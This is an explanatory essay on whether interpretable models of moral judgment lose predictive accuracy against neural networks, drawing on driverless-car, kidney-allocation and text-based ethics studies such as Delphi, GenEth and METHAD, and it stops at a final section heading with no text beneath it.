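# Interpretability and Predictive Power in Computational Ethics: How Real Is the Trade-off, and Can Interpretable Models Serve as Benchmarks?

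## What does a computational ethics system predict, and when is it interpretable?

A computational ethics system is a program that predicts people's moral judgments or makes its own. Researchers have built such programs to choose between patients who need the same kidney, to decide whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, and to label everyday conduct as acceptable or wrong. Some are short formulas that a person could work out by hand. Others are neural networks, which process their input using thousands or billions of learned numbers that have no individual meaning. People can check the formulas more easily but commonly expect the networks to predict better, so choosing between them can seem to require a trade-off.

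Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version of the trade-off between interpretability and predictive power in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, which presents a system that sorts written dilemmas by ethical theory. They write that an accurate but opaque model is difficult to trust, while an explainable model with weak predictions "may struggle to serve as a practical computational ethics benchmark". They make this claim in part of one sentence at the end of their introduction. It motivates their design, but they don't test it in their experiments, and they never ask people which model they would trust.

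For support, they cite Zia Uddin's chapter "Trustworthy AI and Explainability" in *Trustworthy Multimodal Intelligent Systems for Independent Living* (2025), a book about technology that helps elderly or vulnerable people live at home. The book covers topics such as wearable sensors, fall alerts and activity recognition, and no chapter title mentions moral judgment. Fall detection has a right answer, because the person either fell or did not, but many moral dilemmas have no answer that everyone accepts. A trade-off in home-care technology would therefore be weak evidence for the same trade-off in ethics.

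The dilemma may still be real, but whether it is depends largely on what "accurate", "explainable" and "benchmark" mean, and the literature uses each word in more than one way.

### What people judge and what is right

In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) set out a framework for the field, modeled on David Marr's explanation of vision as an algorithm that turns one kind of information into another. They want a procedure for ethics that is precise enough to take a description of a case and return a judgment. The framework is meant to help engineers build AI systems that behave ethically and to describe human moral judgment in computational terms.

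A kidney exchange program that maximizes the number of transplants will often find several solutions of equal size that give kidneys to different people, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. Researchers can ask members of the public which features of a patient matter morally, have them choose between pairs of hypothetical patients, and train a model to learn the weight people put on each feature. The weights can then break ties in the exchange, and they also describe how people think about the problem.

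Awad and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right and wrong, from normative ethics, the study of what is right and wrong. The two can give different answers when the public and the relevant experts disagree. Their example is a German commission, established in 2016, whose ethical principles for autonomous vehicles prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save. Surveys found that the public would typically spare the young over the old. A model trained on the public's answers would therefore learn to favor the young. It could predict new answers very well and still break the commission's rule whenever age changed its decision.

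The accuracy score can't settle whether the commission got it wrong, because it measures only agreement with the people who answered the survey. Awad and colleagues raise a similar problem about hospital triage. An algorithm trained on past decisions might reveal factors that clinicians use without naming them, and some of those factors may be sound while others are prejudices. Somebody has to decide which are sound, which is one reason to want a model that people can read.

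Predictive power belongs to the descriptive side. It is how well a model's outputs match judgments that were absent from its training data.

### Accuracy, AUC and the ceiling

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the recorded one. Most models output a score, so accuracy depends on the cut-off above which a case counts as "wrong". AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a cut-off. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page for developers, defines it as the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Coin flipping gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

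Suppose a model scores four acts for wrongness, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to the two that people condemned and 0.6 and 0.2 to the two that they accepted. There are four ways to pair a condemned act with an accepted one, and the model ranks three of the pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Its accuracy is 50% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 75% with a cut-off of 0.3. AUC and accuracy also differ when one answer is much more common than the other. If people accepted 90% of the acts in a collection, a program that calls every act acceptable is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5 because it doesn't rank any act above another.

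Neither number means much unless we know the best possible score. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) points out that 55% accuracy is very good for predicting whether a stock will rise but very poor for predicting how a planet will move. In moral judgment, the best possible score is limited largely because people disagree.

Suppose that 100 people face the same dilemma and 80 of them choose to swerve. A model whose only input is the dilemma cannot distinguish between them, so it does best by always answering "swerve", which matches 80 people. Answering "swerve" at random 80% of the time would match only 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The *ceiling*, the best score that any such model could reach on these judgments, is therefore 80%. For a collection of dilemmas, the ceiling is the average percentage of people who chose the majority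 answer.

This ceiling applies to predictions of individual answers. If the model predicts the majority's verdict instead, "swerve" is correct and the model can score 100%. The two scores can differ widely. If many dilemmas each split people 80 to 20, a model that picks the majority's option in nine out of ten dilemmas is 90% accurate when scored against majorities but 74% accurate when scored against individuals (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

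Fudenberg and colleagues propose a measure that takes the ceiling into account. They call it completeness:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{error of the model}}{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{irreducible error}}$$

The irreducible error is the error that even the ideal predictor makes. In the example, coin flipping is wrong 50% of the time, the model 26% and the ideal predictor 20%, so the model's completeness is 0.24 / 0.30, or 80%. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the irreducible error with table lookup, which records how people answered each distinct case and predicts from those answers. This requires many answers to each case, so it is feasible when researchers show the same few dilemmas to thousands of people but doesn't work for a collection of personal stories with one verdict each.

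The highest accuracy a model can reach also depends on its input. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) gave the same people the same choices between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one contested case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, was underweight, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years, was obese, had waited three years, had no dependents and would be able to work more hours after the transplant. The answers split 52.9% to 47.1% in favor of A, so a model that receives only the two descriptions can be right at most 52.9% of the time. But participants gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time, so a model that also had each person's earlier answers could reach about 86%. In the study's two other contested cases, the majorities were 63.2% and 71.9%, while personal consistency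 was 85.8% and 87.9%.

So even a model fitted to one person can't reach 100% accuracy, because people change their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 participants over three to five sessions and found that people changed their answer to an identical case 6–20% of the time on average, more often when the case involved many trade-offs. They then trained a neural network on each person's answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones. Some of a model's apparent failure is therefore due to the person's inconsistency, but that inconsistency may not all be noise. Many participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, and a model that tracked this drift might predict some of the changes.

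### Interpretable models and explanations of opaque ones

An *interpretable model* is one whose own rules or weights a person can read and follow from input to verdict. A common kind is the choice model, which gives each option a value by adding up weighted features and turns the difference in value into a probability of choice. Keswani and colleagues use one to estimate how hard each participant found each case. For patients A and B it has the form

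$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \sum_F \beta_F \, (A_F - B_F)$$

where $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values on feature $F$, such as years of life gained, and $\beta_F$ is the weight on that feature.

Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained and 0.5 for each child (these numbers are invented). Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children; patient B would gain 10 years and has one child. The difference in value is 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in A's favor, which gives a 62% chance that the person chooses A. Anyone can see how the weights produce this prediction, and can work out that if B had a second child, the chance would be 50%. Someone who thinks that children should not count can object to the 0.5 weight.

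Interpretable models can take forms other than weighted sums. Awad and colleagues describe a formal version of the question "what if everyone did that?" It counts the people who would want to do the act, estimates the consequences if they all did it, and converts the result into a degree of acceptability.

An *opaque model* is a model whose path from input to verdict people cannot follow, even when they can inspect all its numbers. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compares choice models with a neural network on dilemmas about driverless cars. The network is tiny by current standards, with three hidden layers of 32 units, but it has more than 2,000 weights between those layers alone, and no single one sets how much a child counts in the verdict.

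A simple formula does not guarantee that a model is interpretable, because its inputs may have no clear meaning. A weight on "years of life gained" is easy to understand. But Aijaz and colleagues convert each written case into 1,920 unlabeled numbers, and a weighted sum of those would be as hard to interpret as a neural network.

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's verdict that comes from a process separate from the computation that gave the verdict. It might be a list of the words that seem to have influenced the verdict most, or a paragraph of reasons that a language model writes after it has answered. It is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the verdict, but an unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible. Awad and colleagues note that people's explanations of their own decisions are also only sometimes accurate. Unfaithfulness is hardly a problem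 with a choice model, because the weights that a person reads are the ones used to compute the verdict.

The word "explainable" blurs this difference. *Towards Sustainable AI Development* (Begum, Ahmed and Farhana, 2025), for instance, counts both interpretable models and post hoc explanations as explainable AI techniques. The difference matters because, if any post hoc explanation is good enough, developers can easily escape the dilemma by keeping the accurate network and attaching an explanation to it. They may have to give up some accuracy if only interpretable models will do, and the question is how much.

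### Two senses of "benchmark"

In machine learning, a benchmark is usually a *test set*, a collection of labeled cases on which researchers score many systems. Aijaz and colleagues use the word this way for the 450 dilemmas they compiled. But when they describe the dilemma between interpretability and predictive power, they say that a model may struggle to serve as a benchmark. Here the word means a *reference model*, whose performance or verdicts are the standard against which people compare other models. A test set makes no predictions, so the second half of the dilemma, which is about weak predictive power, must refer to reference models.

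Behavioral scientists already use reference models to judge other models, and the reference is often the less readable of the two. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017) asked people to make up sequences of eight coin flips that would look random, then tried to predict the last flip from the first seven. Guessing gives a mean squared error of 0.250. The existing psychological theories reduced it to 0.249, a statistically significant improvement that could have been mistaken for success. Table lookup, which offers no theory, reduced it to 0.243, so the theories achieved only about 15% of the possible improvement.

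Aijaz and colleagues have the reverse in mind, with the explainable model as the standard, so weak prediction is a more natural worry. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) makes a similar point about restrictive economic models, which rule out many patterns of behavior that people could conceivably show. Restrictiveness is a virtue in a theory, but a restrictive model is of little use if it fails to predict what people do.

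## How much accuracy does an interpretable model lose on simple, structured dilemmas?

When researchers describe each dilemma with a short list of features, an interpretable model is about one percentage point less accurate than a neural network, and in some studies it is no less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from two datasets, one that pools millions of decisions about driverless cars and another with a few hundred decisions about kidney patients from each of 55 people.

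### Driverless cars

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a driverless car should do when its brakes fail. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each option kills a different group. The site varies nine factors, such as the number of deaths, the characters' ages, whether they are humans or pets, and whether they are crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Some preferences were very strong. Other things being equal, visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

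In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths tested how well choice models could predict 12.5 million of these decisions, all of them about an empty car and two groups of pedestrians. Their most detailed choice model values each group as

$$V = \sum_c w_c\, x_c + \sum_p b_p\, y_p$$

Here $x_c$ is 1 if a character of type $c$ is in the group and 0 if not, and $w_c$ is the weight on that type. There are 20 types, including girls, doctors and dogs. In the second sum, $y_p$ is 1 if moral principle $p$ applies to the group, and $b_p$ is the weight on that principle. The model has two principles, and both count against a group: one applies if the car would have to swerve to save the group, the other if the group is crossing illegally. The model then turns the two values into a probability:

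$$P(\text{save left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{V_{\text{right}} - V_{\text{left}}}}$$

Suppose the weights, also invented, are 1.2 for a girl, 0.7 for a man, 0.1 for a dog, −0.3 for needing the car to swerve and −0.6 for crossing illegally. The car is heading for a girl on the left who is crossing against the light, while a man and a dog cross legally on the right. Saving the left side has a value of 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3 and saving the right side has a value of 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the model gives a 38% chance that a visitor saves the girl. If the girl were crossing legally and the man and dog illegally, the values would be 0.9 and 0.2, and the chance would be 67%.

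Readable weights are also easy to edit. *Response*, a reply to a commentary on a virtual-reality study of road dilemmas, points out that developers can change a weight or remove a factor to make this kind of model comply with the law or an ethical theory. To apply the German commission's rule against using age, a developer could give the girl the same weight as the man, which lowers the chance of saving her in the original case from 38% to 27%. This deliberate change would make the model less accurate at predicting what the public would choose.

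Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths trained four choice models and a neural network on 80% of the decisions and tested them on the rest.

| Model | What it can weigh | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Every character counts the same | 57.1% | 0.616 |
| Animals vs. people | One weight for humans, one for animals | 63.0% | 0.702 |
| Free weights | A separate weight for each type of character | 73.2% | 0.780 |
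| Free weights and two principles | Also swerving and illegal crossing | 76.3% | 0.826 |
| Neural network | Any combination of the same information | 77.4% | 0.845 |

The network beats the best choice model by 1.1 percentage points, which is 11 more correct predictions in every 1,000. The choice models differ from one another by much more. For instance, giving each type of character its own weight adds 16.1 points to the accuracy of the equal-weights model. So on these dilemmas, the modeler's choice of features affects accuracy far more than whether people can interpret the model. Later networks have not widened the gap. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) reached 77.1% on a different subset of the decisions with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

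### Why the network needs so much data

With little data, the network predicted worse than the choice models. The choice models predicted well with about as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment collects, and more data helped them little. The network kept improving, but it predicted better than the choice models only with more than about 100,000 decisions.

One reason is that the best choice model has 22 weights to estimate, while the network has more than 3,000. The choice model also sensibly assumes that a girl on the left is worth the same as a girl on the right. The network has separate inputs for the two sides and must learn this from examples. It can represent patterns that a sum of weights cannot, but it needs many examples to separate a real pattern from chance. When the researchers added inputs that state the type of dilemma (humans against animals, say, or old against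 young), the network improved on small samples but not on large ones, apparently because with enough data it had already learned these categories from the list of characters.

Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, found that the advantage of deep networks also depends on whether the simpler model has the right form. They compared deep networks with a hierarchical Bayesian model, a classic statistical method, on simulated populations of Moral Machine visitors. The networks did better when the Bayesian model's assumptions did not match how the simulated people chose. A researcher with a few thousand judgments and a reasonable idea of which features matter therefore has little reason to expect better predictions from a network.

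### How complete is the choice model?

Completeness takes into account how much accuracy there was to gain, which determines whether a 1.1-point loss is large. If the naive rule is coin flipping and the network stands in for the ideal predictor, the choice model's completeness is (76.3 − 50) / (77.4 − 50), or 96%. For comparison, Fudenberg and colleagues calculated 95% for cumulative prospect theory, an influential model of how people value gambles, using 179 students' answers about 50 lotteries.

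The 96% is an upper estimate, because an ideal predictor might do better than this network. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) repeated the comparison on 15.2 million decisions and added a stricter standard, a lookup table. The choice model with two principles predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly, the network 76.8% and the table 80.4%. Measured against the table, the choice model's completeness falls to 84% and the network's is 88%.

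The table's 80.4% accuracy is inflated, though, because the researchers scored the table on the same decisions they used to build it. If three people answer a dilemma by tossing coins, the majority's answer will match 75% of their answers on average, although nobody can predict a new toss correctly more than half the time. The Moral Machine showed visitors millions of distinct dilemmas, so many of them probably have few answers and are prone to this effect. The highest achievable accuracy should lie between the network's score and the table's, which puts the choice model's completeness somewhere between 84% and 96%.

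High completeness is less impressive in a model that could have fitted any data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which depends on how closely a model can fit made-up data. Because the choice model's weights are free, it would fit just as well if the public preferred saving cats to saving babies, so its success is not evidence for any particular ranking of lives. Its success does suggest that most people's choices are roughly additive, because a model that only sums weights can't represent exceptions.

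The choice model loses some accuracy on exceptions, a few of them serious. When a pregnant woman crossed illegally in front of the car and a cat crossed legally on the other side, 77.9% of visitors saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%, but the choice model predicted 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. A carmaker would worry about that mistake much more than the 1.1-point accuracy gap suggests. Such mistakes can be corrected, though. Adding six principles, including one that favors humans over animals, raised the choice model's accuracy to 77.1%.

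### Kidney patients, one person at a time

The Moral Machine models make the same prediction for everyone, so they lose accuracy whenever people disagree. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, instead fitted a separate model to each person. They used the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected to study the stability of moral preferences, but removed the cases that participants saw repeatedly. This left an average of about 383 answers per person for the 15 people in Study One and about 330 for the 40 people in Study Two.

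Their interpretable model has two stages. In the first, it "edits" each feature, converting the raw value into a score. One person's score for dependents might rise steadily with the number of dependents, while another's might jump at the first dependent and then stay flat. In the second stage, the model adds up each patient's scores and compares the totals:

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \big[h_i(A_i) - h_i(B_i)\big]\Big)$$

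where $h_i$ is the editing rule for feature $i$ and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in totals into a probability. If every editing rule is a straight line, this is logistic regression, the ordinary choice model. Cousins and colleagues also let one feature, which they select separately for each person, change the editing rules for the others. A person might care about years of life gained only when the patient has no dependents, for example.

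They derive this form from assumptions about how a sensible person chooses. One is that the order in which the two patients appear should not matter. Another is that a person's preferences between A and B and between B and C should determine their preference between A and C. A third is that the effect of changing two features at once should follow from the effects of each change alone, though Cousins and colleagues relax this assumption to let features interact. These assumptions are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but people sometimes violate even the first two.

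The researchers trained each model on 70% of a person's answers, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. They also tested the models on five simulated decision-makers that followed rules the researchers had written.

| Model | Can people read it? | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
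| Neural network | No | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest (100 decision trees combined) | No | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree (a series of if-then splits) | Yes | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Neither opaque model beat logistic regression on the real participants' answers. This is weak evidence about what networks can do in general, since each one had only about 230 to 270 answers to learn from. The models may also have been close to the highest accuracy possible, given how often people contradict their own earlier answers. But a model of one person will usually have only a few hundred answers to learn from, because few people will answer thousands of kidney dilemmas.

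The decision tree is at least as easy to read as a set of curves, yet it was 7 points less accurate than the two-stage model in Study One and 11 points less accurate in Study Two. The apparent loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model therefore depends on which one is compared with the neural network, since the loss is large for the tree but negligible for logistic regression.

### What the weights miss

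Participant P4 in Study One shows what the two-stage model adds. Each patient had four features: number of dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and number of past serious violent crimes. According to P4's two-stage model, dependents and drinking mattered most, and crimes hardly mattered. Having one dependent rather than none made a large difference, but a second made little. Life gained counted only when the patient had no dependents.

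Logistic regression showed that dependents and drinking were important and that crimes were not, but it missed the rest because it has to give every additional dependent the same weight. Suppose a person gives 2 points for the first dependent and 0.2 for the second. The best linear fit gives about 1.1 points for each. If patient A has two dependents and patient B has one but drinks less, which is worth 0.5 points, the linear model scores A higher by 0.6 points, while the person scores B higher by 0.3.

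For P4, this flexibility raised accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.78, and both figures varied by 0.04 or 0.05 from one split to another. The main argument for the two-stage model is therefore that it describes the person better, which is harder to verify than a prediction. Simulated decision-makers make this easier to check because their rules are known. One of them gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added. The two-stage model recovered both thresholds, which are hard to see in the logistic model or the decision tree. But it did not beat the other models for a decision-maker who counted how many features favored each patient, because it scores each patient separately and that rule requires comparing the patients one feature at a time.

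Interviews give a more direct view of how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the US public to choose between kidney patients and explain their reasons. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, one considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

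The two-stage model would also fail to capture some of their rules. One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, so the importance of that feature depended on both patients at once. Others decided hard cases by a single feature, which varied between participants. Still, when the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants chose adding up weighted features as the closest to their own, although they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

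Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues conclude that an interpretable model does not necessarily make decisions the way people do. A choice model's weights can faithfully explain its own prediction but poorly explain the person's decision, and the model's accuracy will not always reveal this. In Study One, logistic regression and the two-stage model both had an average accuracy of 0.90, even though their explanations of the same person's decisions can be quite different.

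The difference can matter when a model is applied to cases unlike those it was trained on. No patient in the two kidney studies had more than two dependents. For a patient with five, the straight line in the example above would give 5.5 points, while a person who cares mainly about whether there are any dependents might give little more than 2. This would hardly matter if the model were used only to summarize past answers, but a hospital that used it to rank new patients would be relying on a rule the person never held.

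### Features chosen in advance

All these results come from dilemmas that researchers had already reduced to a few features. The kidney studies described each patient by four or five features. In the Moral Machine comparison, 42 numbers specified each dilemma completely: 20 for the characters on each side, one for the car's position and one for the crossing signal. The choice model received the same information as the network, as features that already had a moral meaning, such as "girl" or "crossing illegally", so neither model had to infer from a description who was at risk or what they had done.

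Choosing the features in advance also leaves out things that people care about. Two interviewees said that a patient's children matter only if they are young, but a model that receives only the number of dependents cannot apply that rule. Some interviewees asked for more information about the patients and said it might change their answer. Visitors to the Moral Machine know exactly who will die, but *Response* observes that situations on the road are almost never prototypical and that a factor may be present only to some degree or with some probability.

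The format also forces people to choose even when they are unsure. Visitors to the Moral Machine can pick only one of two outcomes, and participants in the kidney studies had to give the kidney to A or B. One interviewee chose the patient who would live longer while "in a spot of indecisiveness", and another said they would not sleep well after deciding. In a model's training data, their answers would look the same as those of someone with no doubts.

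## Does the loss grow when dilemmas are written in ordinary language?

The loss is probably larger for dilemmas written in ordinary language, because an interpretable model can weigh only the features that someone or something has already identified in the text. Many people would condemn killing a bear, but few would condemn killing it to save a child, and killing it to please a child sounds wrong again. A choice model could have one weight for harming an animal and another for protecting a child, but it can't apply them until something turns the words into features.

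Researchers have handled this step in several ways. A person can read the case and enter the features, a program can look up each word in a list, or a neural network can predict a verdict directly from the text. Few studies have tried more than one of these methods on the same cases, so the predictive power lost to interpretability is harder to measure here than it was for driverless cars.

### Delphi

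Delphi goes directly from text to a moral verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025) started with an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained to answer common-sense questions, then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

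The collection combines four earlier datasets. By far the largest consists of short rules about everyday behavior, for example that protecting other people's feelings is kind. Jiang and colleagues automatically reworded many of these rules. For example, they changed "kind" to "rude" and trained Delphi to disagree with the result. The 1.7 million examples therefore come from a smaller number of separate human judgments.

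Delphi responds to a typed moral claim with agreement or disagreement. It classifies a typed situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". The phrase can be informative, since "it's dangerous" and "it's rude" are different criticisms, but it is part of the verdict and doesn't show which words in the description led to that verdict.

On 1,000 examples Delphi had not seen, a majority of three crowdworkers judged its answer plausible 92.8% of the time. This test was fairly generous, because two opposite answers to a contested question could both seem plausible. The score is therefore not comparable with the 76–77% that models reached on the Moral Machine, where they had to match one particular visitor's choice. Many situations in the Norm Bank are also much easier than a choice between two groups of pedestrians.

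Delphi needed little moral training to do well. With 0.1% of the training data, fewer than 2,000 examples, its accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 93.2% with all of the data. The driverless-car network needed about 100,000 decisions to overtake a choice model, but it started with no knowledge, while Delphi started from a model trained on large amounts of text.

Jiang and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models from OpenAI. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, GPT-3.5 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%. The researchers conclude that general training does not fully equip a model to predict moral judgments. But GPT-3's score rose to 82.8%, above GPT-4's, when its prompt included some solved examples. Much of GPT-3's disadvantage apparently came from not having seen how the crowdworkers labeled examples.

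These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 dates from 2023. *Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) tested three open language models by prompting them to judge whether 300 acts deserved blame, support or neither. The models matched the majority of survey participants about 30% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers. Two of the three models were very small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous acts, so the result doesn't mean that language models have become worse since GPT-4. Neither study shows how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

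### Where Delphi fails

Delphi handles added context well. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of varying complexity, such as ignoring a phone call, ignoring a call from your boss, and ignoring a call from your boss outside working hours. When an extra detail made people's judgments more or less favorable, Delphi's prediction always moved in the same direction. It also matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases.

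Delphi's mistakes are harder to anticipate. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 8,094 statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, for example that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi rejected the right in 1.3% of all the statements, but in about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. Adding the word "should" reduced the overall rate to 0.2%, so some of these errors may have occurred because Delphi treated the statements as descriptions of how the world is. Delphi also answered that eating with your left hand is normal in India, where many people find it offensive, and had trouble with unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

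No one can find these errors by reading the model's 11 billion parameters, so the researchers found them by trying inputs. As a first remedy, they took about 78,000 questions that people had typed into a public demonstration of Delphi, asked crowdworkers to correct the answers, and trained a new version on the corrections. Its error rate on the rights test was 0.7%, a real improvement, but nobody can tell from the new parameters which mistakes remain.

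### MoralStrength

MoralStrength is a list of about 1,000 words that crowdworkers rated for how strongly each expresses a virtue or vice. The ratings cover five areas of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. To score a sentence, a program finds the listed words in it and combines their ratings. Anyone can see which words produced a score.

*NLP and reinforcement learning to generate morally aligned text* (De Leeuw, 2023), a student thesis at TU Delft, tested the list on *Suspect*, a text-based murder mystery in which players type their actions. Earlier researchers had labeled 107 of the game's actions as bad and 9 as good. De Leeuw and four other students then marked which of the five areas each action involved. MoralStrength detected any moral content in only 31.6% of the actions. The students thought almost half of the actions involved authority, but MoralStrength detected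 it in fewer than 2%.

The causes are easy to trace. MoralStrength missed slapping someone and petting a dog because "slap" and "pet" are not on its word list, though they could easily be added. Other errors come from ignoring context, and a longer list would not correct them. For example, MoralStrength treated breaking into a car with a crowbar as harm to a living being because the description contained the word "destruction", and it gave washing your hands the highest possible score for purity.

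The thesis was meant to compare MoralStrength with an opaque model, but that model had too little training data and gave inconsistent results, so the thesis compared MoralStrength with the students' own labels instead. The 31.6% therefore shows how far a word list falls short of five computer science students, and a working opaque model might have fallen short of them too. According to its developers, MoralStrength had predicted well on tweets, so some of the failure comes from moving it to a new kind of text.

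### GenEth

GenEth leaves the reading to people. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that learns ethical rules from cases that an ethicist enters. For each case, the ethicist names the duties at stake, rates two possible actions on each duty with small whole numbers, and indicates which action is better. The program then looks for the most general rule that gives the right answer in every case. The rule has the form

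$$p(a_1, a_2) = \bigvee_j \bigwedge_i \left(\Delta d_i \ge v_{i,j}\right)$$

where $\Delta d_i$ is how much better action $a_1$ does than $a_2$ on duty $i$, and $v_{i,j}$ is the minimum that clause $j$ requires. Action $a_1$ is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause.

One example is a car that can take control from its driver. From six cases, GenEth learned a rule with five clauses. One clause says that the car should take over if this improves its rating for keeping to the speed limit by at least 1 point and lowers its rating for preventing imminent harm by no more than 1. When a driver is speeding for no good reason, taking over gains 4 points on the speed limit and loses none on preventing harm, so the clause applies. When the driver is rushing a passenger to the hospital, taking over gains 2 points on the speed limit but loses 2 on preventing harm. None of the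 five clauses applies, so the driver stays in control.

A user can read the whole rule and trace each clause back to the cases that led to it. The rule can also directly represent exceptions like the hospital trip. Anderson and Anderson had proved earlier that a weighted sum cannot capture all such relationships between duties.

Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice dilemmas in a test of GenEth, covering medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every dilemma. But 60% of the dilemmas were cases GenEth had learned its rules from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with all of its answers. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (85%).

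This is still high agreement for such short rules. However, a person had already done the difficult part by turning each story into numbers, and changing a rating by one point can reverse the answer. If someone rated a similar hospital trip as losing only 1 point on harm, the car would take over. A readable rule may therefore depend on ratings that are hard to explain.

### METHAD

METHAD, a prototype adviser for hospitals, also relies on people to enter the features, but its cases are closer to real dilemmas. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes the program, which is designed to advise on whether to go ahead with a treatment. The user answers 20 questions about, for example, the likely gain in life expectancy, the side effects, and whether the patient can make decisions. METHAD then applies three principles from a well-known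 textbook of medical ethics to the answers: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The researchers left out the textbook's fourth principle, justice, because countries disagree about how to distribute medical resources.

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 labeled nodes with 54 weighted connections between them. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it:

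$$a_i(t+1) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\, a_j(t)\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of node $j$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to node $i$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The calculation repeats until the values stop changing. The final node's value is the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favor). Because each node has a name, an ethicist can check whether, for example, the patient's capacity to decide raises the value of the autonomy node. Tracing a verdict through several rounds of calculation takes more work than adding up the weights in a choice model.

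Meier and colleagues had 69 cases, mostly from textbooks. Where a book did not suggest an answer, their own ethics team decided what a hospital committee would probably recommend. They trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits. It gave the expected recommendation in 92% of training cases but only 75% of test cases. Its performance varied greatly between types of case.

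| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The percentages are rough because there are so few cases, and the mental health figure rests on only three. METHAD also did well on refusals only after the researchers changed its training cases. At first it was biased toward treating competent patients against their will, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. In many of the training cases, a large benefit with few side effects had been a reason to treat. The researchers added versions of these cases in which autonomy was decisive, which reduced the bias.

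### Is a weak but explainable model useful?

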